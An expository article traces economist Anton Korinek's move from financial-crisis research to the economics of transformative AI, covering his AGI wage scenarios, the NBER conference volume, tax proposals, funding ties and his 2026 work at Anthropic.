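# Anton Korinek's role in building the economics of transformative AI as a field

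## Korinek's turn from financial crises to AGI scenarios, 2015 to 2024

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies what would happen to growth, wages and public policy if machines came to match human abilities. He started out in international macroeconomics, studying financial crises, and began moving to artificial intelligence in 2015, when hardly anyone in his profession worked on human-level AI. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine, he told Sablik (2025) that "up until very recently, almost nobody took this possibility seriously." By September 2026 he was leading research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as Cole reported in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). Following his career is one way to trace how the subject entered mainstream economics, though it is harder to tell how much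 of that was his doing.

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the cognitive work that humans can do. AGI would be transformative, but Korinek pointed out to Sablik that a collection of powerful systems short of AGI could be too. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Korinek puts it at roughly two-thirds and thinks that taxes on labor bring in an even larger part of government revenue, so a collapse in wages would be a fiscal problem as well as a social one. A task-based model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Economists can use it to study what happens to wages when machines take over a tenth, nine-tenths, or all of the tasks.

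### The change of subject

Korinek wrote his doctoral thesis at Columbia, on dollar borrowing in emerging markets, under Joseph Stiglitz, who won the Nobel prize for work on markets with imperfect information. For the next decade he studied how borrowers in such countries ignore the harm they do to others in a crisis, when everyone sells at once and prices fall. Economists call harm that travels through prices a pecuniary externality. With Olivier Jeanne he worked out a remedy, a tax on borrowing that makes borrowers pay for the harm. His CV (Korinek 2021) lists papers on these questions in the *American Economic Review* and the *Review of Economic Studies*, and stays at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and several central banks. He therefore came to AI with a standing in ordinary macroeconomics that most people writing about AGI at the time lacked.

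His reasons were partly technical. As a teenager in Austria he had taught himself programming and studied neural networks, and when deep learning took off in the early 2010s he noticed that progress was faster than people had expected in the 1990s. He told Sablik that if the brain is a complicated neural network, it is natural to ask whether artificial networks will eventually do everything else that brains do, and how soon. The question became personal when his first child was born in 2015. He thought then that very powerful AI would arrive within a couple of decades, almost certainly within his daughter's lifetime.

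Before Korinek joined the University of Virginia in 2018, he warned his future colleagues, "I am shifting my research towards AI." According to Cole, they were supportive, and he found others with similar interests in an interdisciplinary group on human and machine intelligence. The shift took years. In 2018 he taught his first course on AI alongside the standard macroeconomics sequence. Sablik writes that he turned his attention exclusively to AI over the decade, but his 2021 CV shows that he was still writing for the IMF on capital flows and modeling the economics of COVID infections in 2020.

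### Progress that leaves workers worse off

Korinek wrote his first substantial work on AI for a September 2017 conference held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the US network through which much mainstream economics first circulates. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argued that economists, who often say that technical progress can make everybody better off, also have to explain how to make that happen.

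Whether workers lose depends on the invention, and a labor-saving invention reduces the demand for labor at the going wage. In their simplest model, a machine substitutes perfectly for a worker. Each extra machine earns what it produces, but it also makes labor more plentiful relative to traditional capital, so wages fall and the owners of that capital gain what workers lose.

Compensation is possible in principle because total output has gone up. Korinek and Stiglitz defended this familiar point in an unusual way. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, they would insure against falling wages. The winners would then pay the losers, and nobody would have a reason to oppose the machines. No such market exists, because nobody can write a contract on something that hasn't been invented, and inventors know more than workers about what is coming.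 A transfer after the fact replaces the missing insurance. On this view it makes the economy more efficient, while its opponents see it as interference with the market. The reasoning comes directly from Korinek's work on financial crises. The fall in wages is again a pecuniary externality, and the two economists cite Korinek's paper on the subject with Eduardo Dávila.

They also argued that the owners of resources in fixed supply, such as land, could pay. Once machines can do a worker's job and firms can build as many machines as they like, labor stops being scarce. The fixed resources then limit growth, and their owners collect the gains. A government can tax these resources without shrinking the supply, and pay workers from the proceeds.

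The scheme may fail in practice for several reasons. Redistribution can reduce output so much that workers remain worse off even after the transfer. Markets may also work so badly that an invention makes everyone poorer. The paper's example is farming in the early twentieth century, when better methods drove down crop prices, farmers who were ruined could not borrow to move to the cities, and manufacturers lost their rural customers. Innovators once gained from publicly funded schooling because they needed skilled workers, but owners of sufficiently smart machines would not, and they could spend part of their wealth resisting taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz considered the favorable case likely, but they set the politics aside in a footnote as a question "maybe even more difficult" than their own. They showed that compensation is affordable under plausible conditions, but not that workers have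 reason to expect it.

AGI was already part of the argument at this stage, though mostly a minor one. The last part of the paper speculates, by its own description, about superhuman intelligence. A few months later, Korinek and Stiglitz contrasted two camps in their slides for a Washington conference, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018). The "pessimists" see AI as just the latest wave of automation, with nothing to worry about in the long run, while the "optimists" expect AGI to make human labor redundant.

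Tyler Cowen of George Mason University discussed Korinek and Stiglitz's paper at the NBER conference, as he noted on his blog (Cowen 2017). His chapter, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowen 2019), follows theirs in the conference volume. It does not name them, but much of it bears on their approach. Cowen complained that most analyses look only at production. Automation also makes goods cheaper, so workers who lose pay recover some of the loss as consumers. He thought the largest effects on income might fall across borders, on poor countries that could no longer industrialize through low wages, and that voters rarely support large transfers to foreigners.

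Cowen's sharpest criticism is of redistribution itself. In Brunei and Qatar, citizens already live off a rich resource while others do the work, and Cowen doubted that a state which hands out most of national income would remain a Western-style democracy. He added that people may need status and meaningful work, which government payments cannot provide. This is the weakest point of Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy, because a state that relies on taxing a fixed resource and paying its citizens looks a good deal like Qatar. Cowen did not dispute that wages could fall, and he too expected energy and land to become the scarce inputs.

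### An economist at an AI governance institute

In 2020 Korinek became a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was its Economics of AI Lead from 2021 to 2024, according to his CV (Korinek 2025). In its report on 2020, GovAI counted nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. In 2021 it left Oxford, became a separate non-profit and raised $3.8 million, with Open Philanthropy among its funders. GovAI described its mission as helping humanity "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI."

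Much of Korinek's work at GovAI involved bringing economists into discussions about AI. He organized a webinar series from 2020 on, and its guests in the first year included Daron Acemoglu, Diane Coyle and Stiglitz on COVID and the economics of AI. Ben Jones and Chad Jones, two leading growth theorists, debated whether AI would eventually cause explosive growth or population decline would leave an empty planet. David Autor, the labor economist, followed in 2021. In the same period Korinek wrote a survey of growth under transformative AI with Philip Trammell, a paper on shared prosperity with Katya Klinova, and another with Stiglitz on AI's effects on developing countries, the problem Cowen had raised. GovAI listed all of these among its output for 2021, along with Korinek's online course on the economics of AI.

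GovAI also trained newcomers through three-month fellowships, 24 of them in 2023, but the students Korinek lists as his own were at Virginia. One of them, Avital Balwit, later wrote a handbook chapter with him about whose goals AI systems should serve. He chaired the dissertation of another, Donghyun Suh.

Economics departments reward articles that other economists will accept, and in 2020 few economists would have accepted AGI as a starting point. At GovAI, AGI was the reason the institute existed. GovAI gave Korinek colleagues whose job was to follow the technology, and a route into work on regulation. In 2023 he co-wrote two of its widely read papers, one on rules for the most capable AI models and the other on the risks of releasing such models openly. Philanthropies concerned with long-run risk also supported him directly, among them the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy.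 But approval from people who already believed in the premise was little evidence of whether economists would accept it. Economics also remained a sideline at GovAI, which hired its first staff researcher on labor automation, Sam Manning, only in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*.

Outside GovAI, Korinek became a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2021. He was one of seven editors of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, and in November 2023 he testified on the workforce at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum.

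### *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*

In September 2022 Korinek saw his first demonstration of a modern chatbot and was, he told Sablik, "quite blown away." He concluded that general-purpose systems would come much sooner than he had thought. This led to a formal analysis in March 2024, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, in which Korinek and Suh (2024) examined how output and wages would behave on the way to full automation. Earlier task-based models, such as those of Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, had focused on economies where plenty of human work remained.

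Korinek and Suh split work into "atomistic" tasks, which are far smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, involves recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank the tasks by complexity, preferably measured as the amount of computation a machine needs. This ranking differs from how hard people find the tasks. People find arithmetic harder than walking over rough ground, for example, but arithmetic takes a machine far less computation.

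A frontier then moves up the ranking. Below it either a machine or a person can do the task, and above it only a person can. The frontier advances exponentially, at a rate that the model takes as given, on the pattern of past growth in computing power. What happens in the end depends on the shape of the ranking. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, some work always remains for people. If there is a limit, because the brain is a finite computer, the frontier passes it on some date and machines can do everything. (The paper's definition of AGI covers all human tasks, physical ones included, which is wider than the usual one.)

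Wages can rise at first because the tasks are complements: production needs some of each, and more of one is a poor replacement for another. When machines take over the easy tasks, output grows and people concentrate on the tasks that still hold production back. But each advance also crowds workers into a smaller set of tasks, which pulls wages down. With K for capital, L for labor and Φ for the share of tasks that machines can do, labor stays scarce only while

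K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labor, the condition fails once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example with that ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Once that share passes about 83 percent, wages fall steeply, by about 85 percent in total. After that, an hour of labor earns only as much as the capital that could replace it, even though there are still some tasks that only people can do.

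In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a machine that does the same hour's work costs $80 today, with the cost halving every two years. After two years the machine costs $40, and the bookkeeper's wage is unaffected. After four years it costs $20, and no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for this work. After ten years the cap is $2.50. The bookkeeper can move to a task that machines cannot do, but the pay there falls as others make the same move, and under full automation no such tasks remain. Cowen's point also applies, since cheaper machine work makes goods cheaper, and $2.50 would buy more than it does now.

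Automation also raises the return on capital, so people invest more, which makes labor relatively scarce again and pushes wages up. Wages therefore depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. If human tasks have no upper limit, then under the parameter values Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

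They took their range for the arrival of AGI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that it might take 5 to 20 years. They simulated four cases.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
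| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid early wave, then a long tail of tasks that resist automation | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the two AGI cases, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, so society as a whole becomes very rich. The model has a single representative household that owns the capital and supplies the labor, so nobody in it goes hungry when wages fall. People who own little besides their labor would depend on the transfers that Korinek and Stiglitz had written about.

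The paper's starting values imply that wages end up nearly two-thirds below their initial level, but the size of that drop depends heavily on a convenient assumption, that one unit of capital does exactly as much of an automated task as one unit of labor. The paper has no data on this. Its assumption that tasks don't change is more contentious, since economists who study automation usually stress that technology creates new work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old mental functions, as writing prompts for a chatbot combines drafting, reading and judging. If machines can do each function, a new combination doesn't protect workers. That argument seems right for full automation but much less decisive for the years before it, when people may find new combinations faster than firms can automate them.

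The effect on wages in the very long run is also less certain than the headline result suggests, because extensions to the model point in opposite directions. With a fixed resource such as minerals in the production function, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if human tasks never run out. If AI automates research as well, growth can accelerate without limit and raise wages. Korinek and Suh consider both forces plausible but say that a model combining them is beyond their scope. They also modeled a policy of holding automation back, which keeps wages growing, but the lost output starts small and eventually approaches everything the economy could have produced.

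### Conditional claims and their premise

Scenario analysis means working out what would follow from each of several assumed paths of AI progress, without claiming that any one of them will happen. Korinek supports it because, he told Sablik, society should prepare plans for the radical paths as well as the mild ones, then activate the right plan once it is clearer how the technology has developed.

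Working with scenarios also suited Korinek's profession. To assess a forecast of AGI by 2030, an economist has to judge progress in machine learning, where economists have no special authority. But an economist can assess a claim such as "if machines can do every task, wages fall to the return on capital" just by checking the algebra, and can usefully debate how easily one task substitutes for another even while finding the date absurd. This is probably a large part of why the approach spread, though the evidence is circumstantial. Korinek and Suh thank seminar participants at Anthropic, Google, GovAI and OpenAI for comments, and those institutions don't represent the discipline as a whole. But in 2024 Korinek also spoke at the Federal Reserve, the IMF and the World Bank, and in September 2025 the NBER held a conference on transformative AI.

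The objection is that a conditional starts to sound like a prediction when it is repeated often enough with equations attached. Three of the four simulations in the 2024 paper contain a wage collapse, and none has AI progress slowing down. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024), written later that year for a conference of the IMF and the Peterson Institute, relies even more heavily on the premise of AGI. "For the sake of clarity," it assumes that AGI will arrive within the foreseeable future and that robots capable of all physical work will follow soon after. It divides economic history by what was scarce. Land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution and labor became scarce afterward, but neither would be scarce after AGI, since machines (M) simply add to labor in the production function Y = A·F(K, L + M). The paper then discusses eight policy problems, from inequality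 and education to antitrust and global governance.

Korinek was fair to state his assumption openly, but he then wrote that the challenges are "directionally correct" even if full AGI does not arrive soon. That claim no longer depends on the assumption and needs its own argument, because partial automation can raise or lower wages in his model with Suh.

Korinek and Suh also give no probabilities for their scenarios, only Hinton's range, which he had offered "without much confidence." A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preparing for the five-year case needs some idea of how likely that case is.

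## The research agenda, the NBER conference and the teaching program, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, the month Korinek and Suh released their scenarios, a group of economists met for a workshop on transformative AI at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Korinek then drew up a list of problems for the profession with Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. In November 2024, the three posed sixteen questions in a white paper, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and thanked the workshop participants for their suggestions. The NBER issued a working paper version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2025). In 2026 the agenda appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

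### Nine challenges

The working paper sorts the problems into nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, economic rivalry between countries, the flow of information, the dangers of AI, people's well-being, and the course of the transition itself. Many of these are standard topics with a new assumption, so an economist who already studies growth or inequality can start work with familiar tools. The questions about power and safety are further from what most economists do.

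The agenda's discussion of power draws on Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows the customers and a farmer knows the soil, and neither could write all of it down for a central planner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask what happens once machine learning can capture this unwritten knowledge and process it cheaply. Large retailers might gain an advantage over single shops, or cheap expertise might help small shops compete. The AI industry itself could become concentrated in a few big companies if ever-larger models keep succeeding, or spread across many as prices fall and open models improve access. They also point out that a central system could allocate goods better and still leave people with less liberty.

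Brynjolfsson later worked on this problem with Zoë Hitzig, and they concluded that AI can make central decision-making more efficient than markets if it can extract local knowledge from the people who hold it. But those people may have good reason to withhold it, as a shopkeeper does when he expects a larger rival to use the information.

On safety, the agenda treats the race between AI developers as an externality. A company that gets ahead keeps most of the reward, but everyone bears the risk that its system will cause a catastrophe, so each company has too little reason to slow down. Economists have long studied such problems, as Korinek did in his work on borrowers in a financial crisis. The agenda also includes the question of how much risk of extinction a given amount of growth would justify.

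Chad Jones of Stanford has since attempted an answer, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death for everybody is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. How much to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones finds that the best level of safety spending probably exceeds 1 percent of GDP a year, with a baseline estimate around 16 percent. The two figures are far apart because the result depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured.

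### The conference at Stanford

Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal organized the NBER conference on transformative AI, held at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief." *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, quotes his instruction to "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists" and work out the consequences for their own subjects. The technology was a "country of geniuses in a data center," Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times faster.

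The 2017 NBER conference had no such rule. The resulting book, published in 2019, dealt mainly with narrow systems, which are good at particular tasks, and Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter ended with speculation about superhuman intelligence. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the 2017 audience that he expected computers eventually to do nearly everything people can do, and Agrawal opened the 2025 meeting by reading from that talk. Stiglitz, Korinek, Restrepo, Chad Jones and Ben Jones wrote for both volumes, which differed less in who took part than in what the organizers asked them to assume.

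Like Korinek's scenarios, the instruction meant that authors did not have to defend a date for AGI, and it kept the question of likelihood out of the papers. Agrawal and colleagues justify studying the scenario on the grounds that it has a "non-zero probability," yet they begin by saying that humanity is at the threshold of perhaps the most consequential economic change since the Industrial Revolution. That opening claim needs a lot of evidence about AI, while a claim of non-zero probability needs hardly any.

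The University of Chicago Press published the proceedings in 2026 as *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026), although the NBER dates one chapter to 2025 (Hadfield and Koh 2025). Several of the sixteen studies concern firms and markets. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb expect businesses to underuse cheap, genius-level AI at first, because managers have designed workflows that don't require anyone to solve hard problems. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton show that when a country buys its AI from a foreign monopolist, its workers can lose their jobs and also find that their money buys less. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe an economy of AI agents that trade on their own behalf, and Peyman Shahidi and colleagues ask what purpose firms would serve once such agents make bargaining almost free. Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock and Eduard Talamàs think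 large companies would lose the advantage of employing the best experts.

Other chapters are about people and what they know. Sam Manning, whom GovAI had hired to study labor automation, and Tomás Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and badly placed to adapt, though they also find that exposed workers tend to be more adaptable than others. Betsey Stevenson asks where people would find meaning without paid work. Jens Ludwig and colleagues propose algorithms that help people make the choices they would endorse on reflection. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan suggest that algorithms could turn scientists' hunches into testable hypotheses. Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet warn that if AI passes on everybody's information, fewer people will have a reason to produce any. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz doubt that official statistics would capture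 the change, since GDP already misses free digital goods.

### Wages set by the price of computation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, adopts an extreme version of the organizers' instruction by assuming that computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work increases or its price rises without end. His examples are producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow while the amount of that work stays fixed.

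Machines eventually take part in all of the bottleneck work. If people alone did one essential task, its quantity would stay fixed while everything around it expanded, and it would pay to send computing power there. In the simplest case, with one type of worker and no supplementary work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + cL),

where Q is the stock of computing power, L the number of workers, c the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A the output from a unit of computing power. A worker is then worth the computing power that he or she saves, so the wage is A × c, and it stays there however rich the economy becomes. Suppose that all workers together are equivalent to 100 units of computing power. When machines supply another 100, labor earns half of national income. When machines supply 9,900, labor earns 1 percent, at the same wage.

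Restrepo cites figures that put the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and eight billion human brains at nearly 10^26, using his low estimate of 10^16 per brain. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, people would still account for almost all of the combined total. More efficient software would bring forward the point at which computers overtake people, but the model does not predict when that will happen.

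Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, which seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. He imagines a group of workers who withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. Since they could always do that, the outside economy must pay them at least as much. The argument works only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the workers also need land, they have to outbid the AI economy for it, as Restrepo acknowledges. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start out with machines that raise their pay, and they can lose that advantage when AGI makes the same capital more valuable elsewhere. Which result is closer to the truth therefore depends mostly on how much of today's pay comes from the land and capital people work with. Restrepo's guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so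 an individual's wage can still drop suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task for which that person's skill was useful.

Fortune (2026) presented the chapter as an argument that most jobs are not important enough to automate. Restrepo says that people might keep doing much of today's work because their wages would be too low to justify using computing power to replace them.

### Bottlenecks in research

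In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), Ben Jones of Northwestern University asked how much AI would speed up research. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. He takes machines and other non-labor costs to be about a third of research spending, in line with official figures, and for illustration he assumes fairly strong bottlenecks. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25, because people would still do the other tasks at the old pace. If AI could do only half of those machine tasks, with equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators still doing the rest, the factor would be 1.44.

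The results change when AI also takes over researchers' tasks. If infinitely capable AI does a quarter of today's human research tasks, progress is 4 times as fast, and if it does nine-tenths, progress is 225 times as fast. Jones counts AI as transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, and by his formula even infinitely capable AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to reach that threshold. AI that is moderately good at many tasks can therefore matter more than AI that is brilliant at a few. He expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development, where experiments take time.

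The model's weak spot is its parameter for bottlenecks, whose value Jones chose for illustration. With the milder value he also plots, the figure of 225 becomes 3,375, while the figure of 2.25 rises only to about 3.4. The model is good at showing that partial automation yields modest gains, but it is much less informative about nearly complete automation, the case the conference was about. Jones says the next job for researchers is to measure these quantities field by field.

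Both chapters cast doubt on the fastest growth forecasts, even though the book assumes transformative AI. Restrepo extends his model to let AI do scientific research and still gets no growth explosion, because output growth settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in computing power. That multiple is 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, which rules out a loop in which AI builds more and better computers that then run more AI. Steady growth could still be very fast. If computing power grew by 20 percent a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30 percent a year, one of the thresholds for transformative AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues list. Daron Acemoglu, who wrote with Restrepo for the 2019 book and expects only small gains from AI, is not among the authors or discussants in University of Chicago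 Press's contents list.

### Taxing an economy without much labor income

In their chapter, Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose a two-stage plan for how governments could raise money if labor's share of income fell toward zero, as it does in Restrepo's model. Governments would first move from taxing labor to taxing consumption, which still brings in revenue when people live on dividends instead of wages. Later, as Korinek explained to Sablik, human consumption might become a small part of the economy because AI systems would be using most output to build more AI systems. Governments would then have to tax the capital behind those systems.

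Agrawal and colleagues single out the result that the right tax rate on AI depends on how patient people are, not on how productive the AI is. This is probably because taxing machines that build more machines lets people consume more today but makes the economy smaller later, so the right rate depends on how much people care about the future. Taxing land, as Korinek and Stiglitz had proposed, involves no such trade-off.

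The second stage also requires AI capital to be inside the country's borders. Korinek wrote in a summary of his research, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2024), that no effective mechanism exists for compensating whole countries that lose from technological change. A country that imports its AI, as in Athey and Scott Morton's chapter, could tax its citizens' consumption but little else.

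### Courses, co-authors and guides

Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at the University of Virginia in August 2025 and became its faculty director. That autumn he was teaching doctoral students to use AI in their work, and he and another father planned a course at their children's primary school. His online course, "The Economics of AI," is open to anyone on Coursera. According to the university's business school (UVA Darden, 2026), Korinek was on leave to work at Anthropic less than a year after EconTAI began.

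A younger group has formed around these questions, though only some of its members were Korinek's students. Suh, who worked with him on the AGI scenarios, was a student. Trammell and Halperin were collaborators who worked as research assistants on the agenda. Trammell also wrote the growth survey with Korinek, and Halperin joined Korinek, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden on a November 2025 paper about whether automating AI research would be enough to cause a growth explosion. Trammell has since become a postdoctoral fellow at Brynjolfsson's lab, where he works with Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones.

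In August 2025 Trammell also gave most of the lectures in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a two-week summer course at Stanford. The course is probably the clearest sign that the field is training new researchers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 48 people took part, 32 of whom were doing or about to start doctorates in economics. They began with task-based models and went on to automated research, bottlenecks, the scaling of AI systems and the trade-off between growth and existential risk. Some of them asked afterward for clearer links between the effects of AI that economists can observe today and the models of what may come later, which is a fair criticism of the literature as well as the course. The lab did not repeat the course in summer 2026.

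Korinek probably reached more economists with his guides to using language models than with his work on AGI. The first was the lead article in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in December 2023, and his university profile lists updates in June and December 2024 and in August 2025, the last on AI agents. The guides cover practical tasks such as finding literature, writing code and checking mathematical derivations. He told Sablik that he also hoped they would make "more people realize how rapidly AI is advancing." An economist with no interest in AGI could start with a tool for cleaning data and come away with a different view of the technology. Drawing on his own experience with the tools, Korinek suggested in his 2024 summary that economists might have only a handful of projects left before machines write better papers, and that they should choose those projects with care.

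He also leads a research and policy network on AI at the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European counterpart to the NBER. In October 2024, VoxDev, a site about development economics, published his advice for researchers in low- and middle-income countries.

### Who pays

Brynjolfsson's lab funded the white paper. The lab receives money from companies, governments and nonprofits, according to the NBER's disclosure page for Agrawal and Brynjolfsson. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported the 2025 conference, according to the NBER. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI, announced a grant of $109,564, roughly enough to employ one junior researcher for a year, for Korinek's research at the University of Virginia (Future of Life Institute 2025).

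Korinek was writing about superhuman AI in 2017, long before this grant, which makes it less likely that money from funders worried about AI risk drew him to the subject. Such funders could still shape a young field by choosing which questions to fund, but the conference volume doesn't seem to promote their concerns. Only Chad Jones's chapter is mainly about existential risk, and some of the others give reasons to expect slower change than AI companies predict.

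A subtler influence is harder to dismiss. Nonprofits that fear powerful AI and companies that sell it disagree about a great deal, but both have reasons to treat its arrival as a serious near-term prospect. The ties to companies are at least as close as those to the nonprofits. Amodei supplied the definition of AI for the conference, and Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Korinek also organized a conference in San Francisco at which Amodei and several senior people from OpenAI took part, as he recounted in UVA Darden's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?*

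The premise already determines which questions come up, so none of this requires anyone to distort a result. The volume has no chapter on what would happen if AI fell short of investors' expectations and left behind idle data centers and unpaid debts. Korinek, who spent a decade studying how such busts spread, would have been among the economists best placed to write one.

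## From adviser to researcher at Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

Korinek's formal tie to Anthropic began with its Economic Advisory Council, which the company announced on April 28, 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*. The council advises Anthropic on AI's effects on jobs and growth, and on where to extend the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work. GuruFocus' *Anthropic Taps Experts on AI's Macro Impact* reports eight members, while Hendrick, in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, reports ten, including economists from the University of Chicago, MIT, the Wharton School and the London School of Economics. The council probably added two members soon after the launch, since Restrepo dates his membership from May 2025.

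Korinek told Hendrick that he would offer "research guidance" and comment on Anthropic's assessments of AI's economic effects. He took no pay, to stay independent as a researcher. Outsiders can't easily tell whether his advice changed the Index, but he later used one of its numbers in his own model.

He played a similar role for governments on the G7's Panel of Experts on AI and Economic and Financial Policymaking. He told UVA Today, the university's news service, that he drafted several sections of its report and helped organize it around scenarios, the method he had used to get economists to discuss AGI. The panel made ten recommendations, such as building AI expertise inside public institutions and writing guidelines for AI in finance. It also gave governments a "policy preparedness matrix" to check their readiness for each scenario.

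In March 2026 Anthropic named Korinek among the founding hires of the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, which combines the company's teams for stress-testing models, studying their effects on society and doing economic research. Zoë Hitzig, Brynjolfsson's co-author on central decision-making, was another founding hire. Korinek took leave from Virginia, though Cole still lists him as co-director of EconTAI. He now heads the Institute's studies of transformative AI. The announcement doesn't mention his seat on the council, where he would now be advising his own employer if he kept it.

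### A model of the economy to 2030

The Institute published his team's model in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Chad Jones and colleagues, follows the US economy month by month to the start of 2030. The model has two groups of workers, who can lose their jobs, whereas Korinek's 2024 model with Suh had one household and no unemployment. AI affects only the "cognitive" group, which covers management, professional, sales and office work and makes up 62 percent of employment.

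The calculation starts with how much of the economy's work AI could affect, how often people actually use it for that work, and how much more productive it makes them. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work and people use it 40 percent of the time, so AI takes part in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of all work. Productivity on that work rises by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57 percent. Labor accounts for 60 percent of income, so the gain for the whole economy is

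0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03.

The same workers and machines produce about 3 percent more. But GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because firms also install more capital to exploit the new technology and to replace workers.

How income is divided between workers and owners of capital depends on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. A worker who uses AI for a task keeps that task, but when AI automates it, the whole payment for it moves to the owners of capital, however small the saving. New tasks for people return some of this income to workers. In the middle scenario, people gain one new task for every four that AI automates. Wages also depend on how quickly firms can add capital. If firms could get as much as they wanted at today's return, workers would receive the full benefit and the average wage would rise by about 5.5 percent. In the model, capital is harder to get, so its owners earn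 more and the average wage rises by only about 2 percent.

Unemployment comes from the movement between the two groups. Demand for cognitive workers falls but their pay adjusts slowly, closing half of the gap in a year, so firms lay people off. Demand for electricians and cooks rises as the economy gets richer, and the laid-off workers look for such jobs at a disadvantage. In normal times, an hour of looking for work in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as an hour of looking in one's own. Korinek and colleagues lower that to 8 percent in the middle scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that many people would be searching at once for jobs that employers had not yet created.

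| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI takes part in | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
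| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

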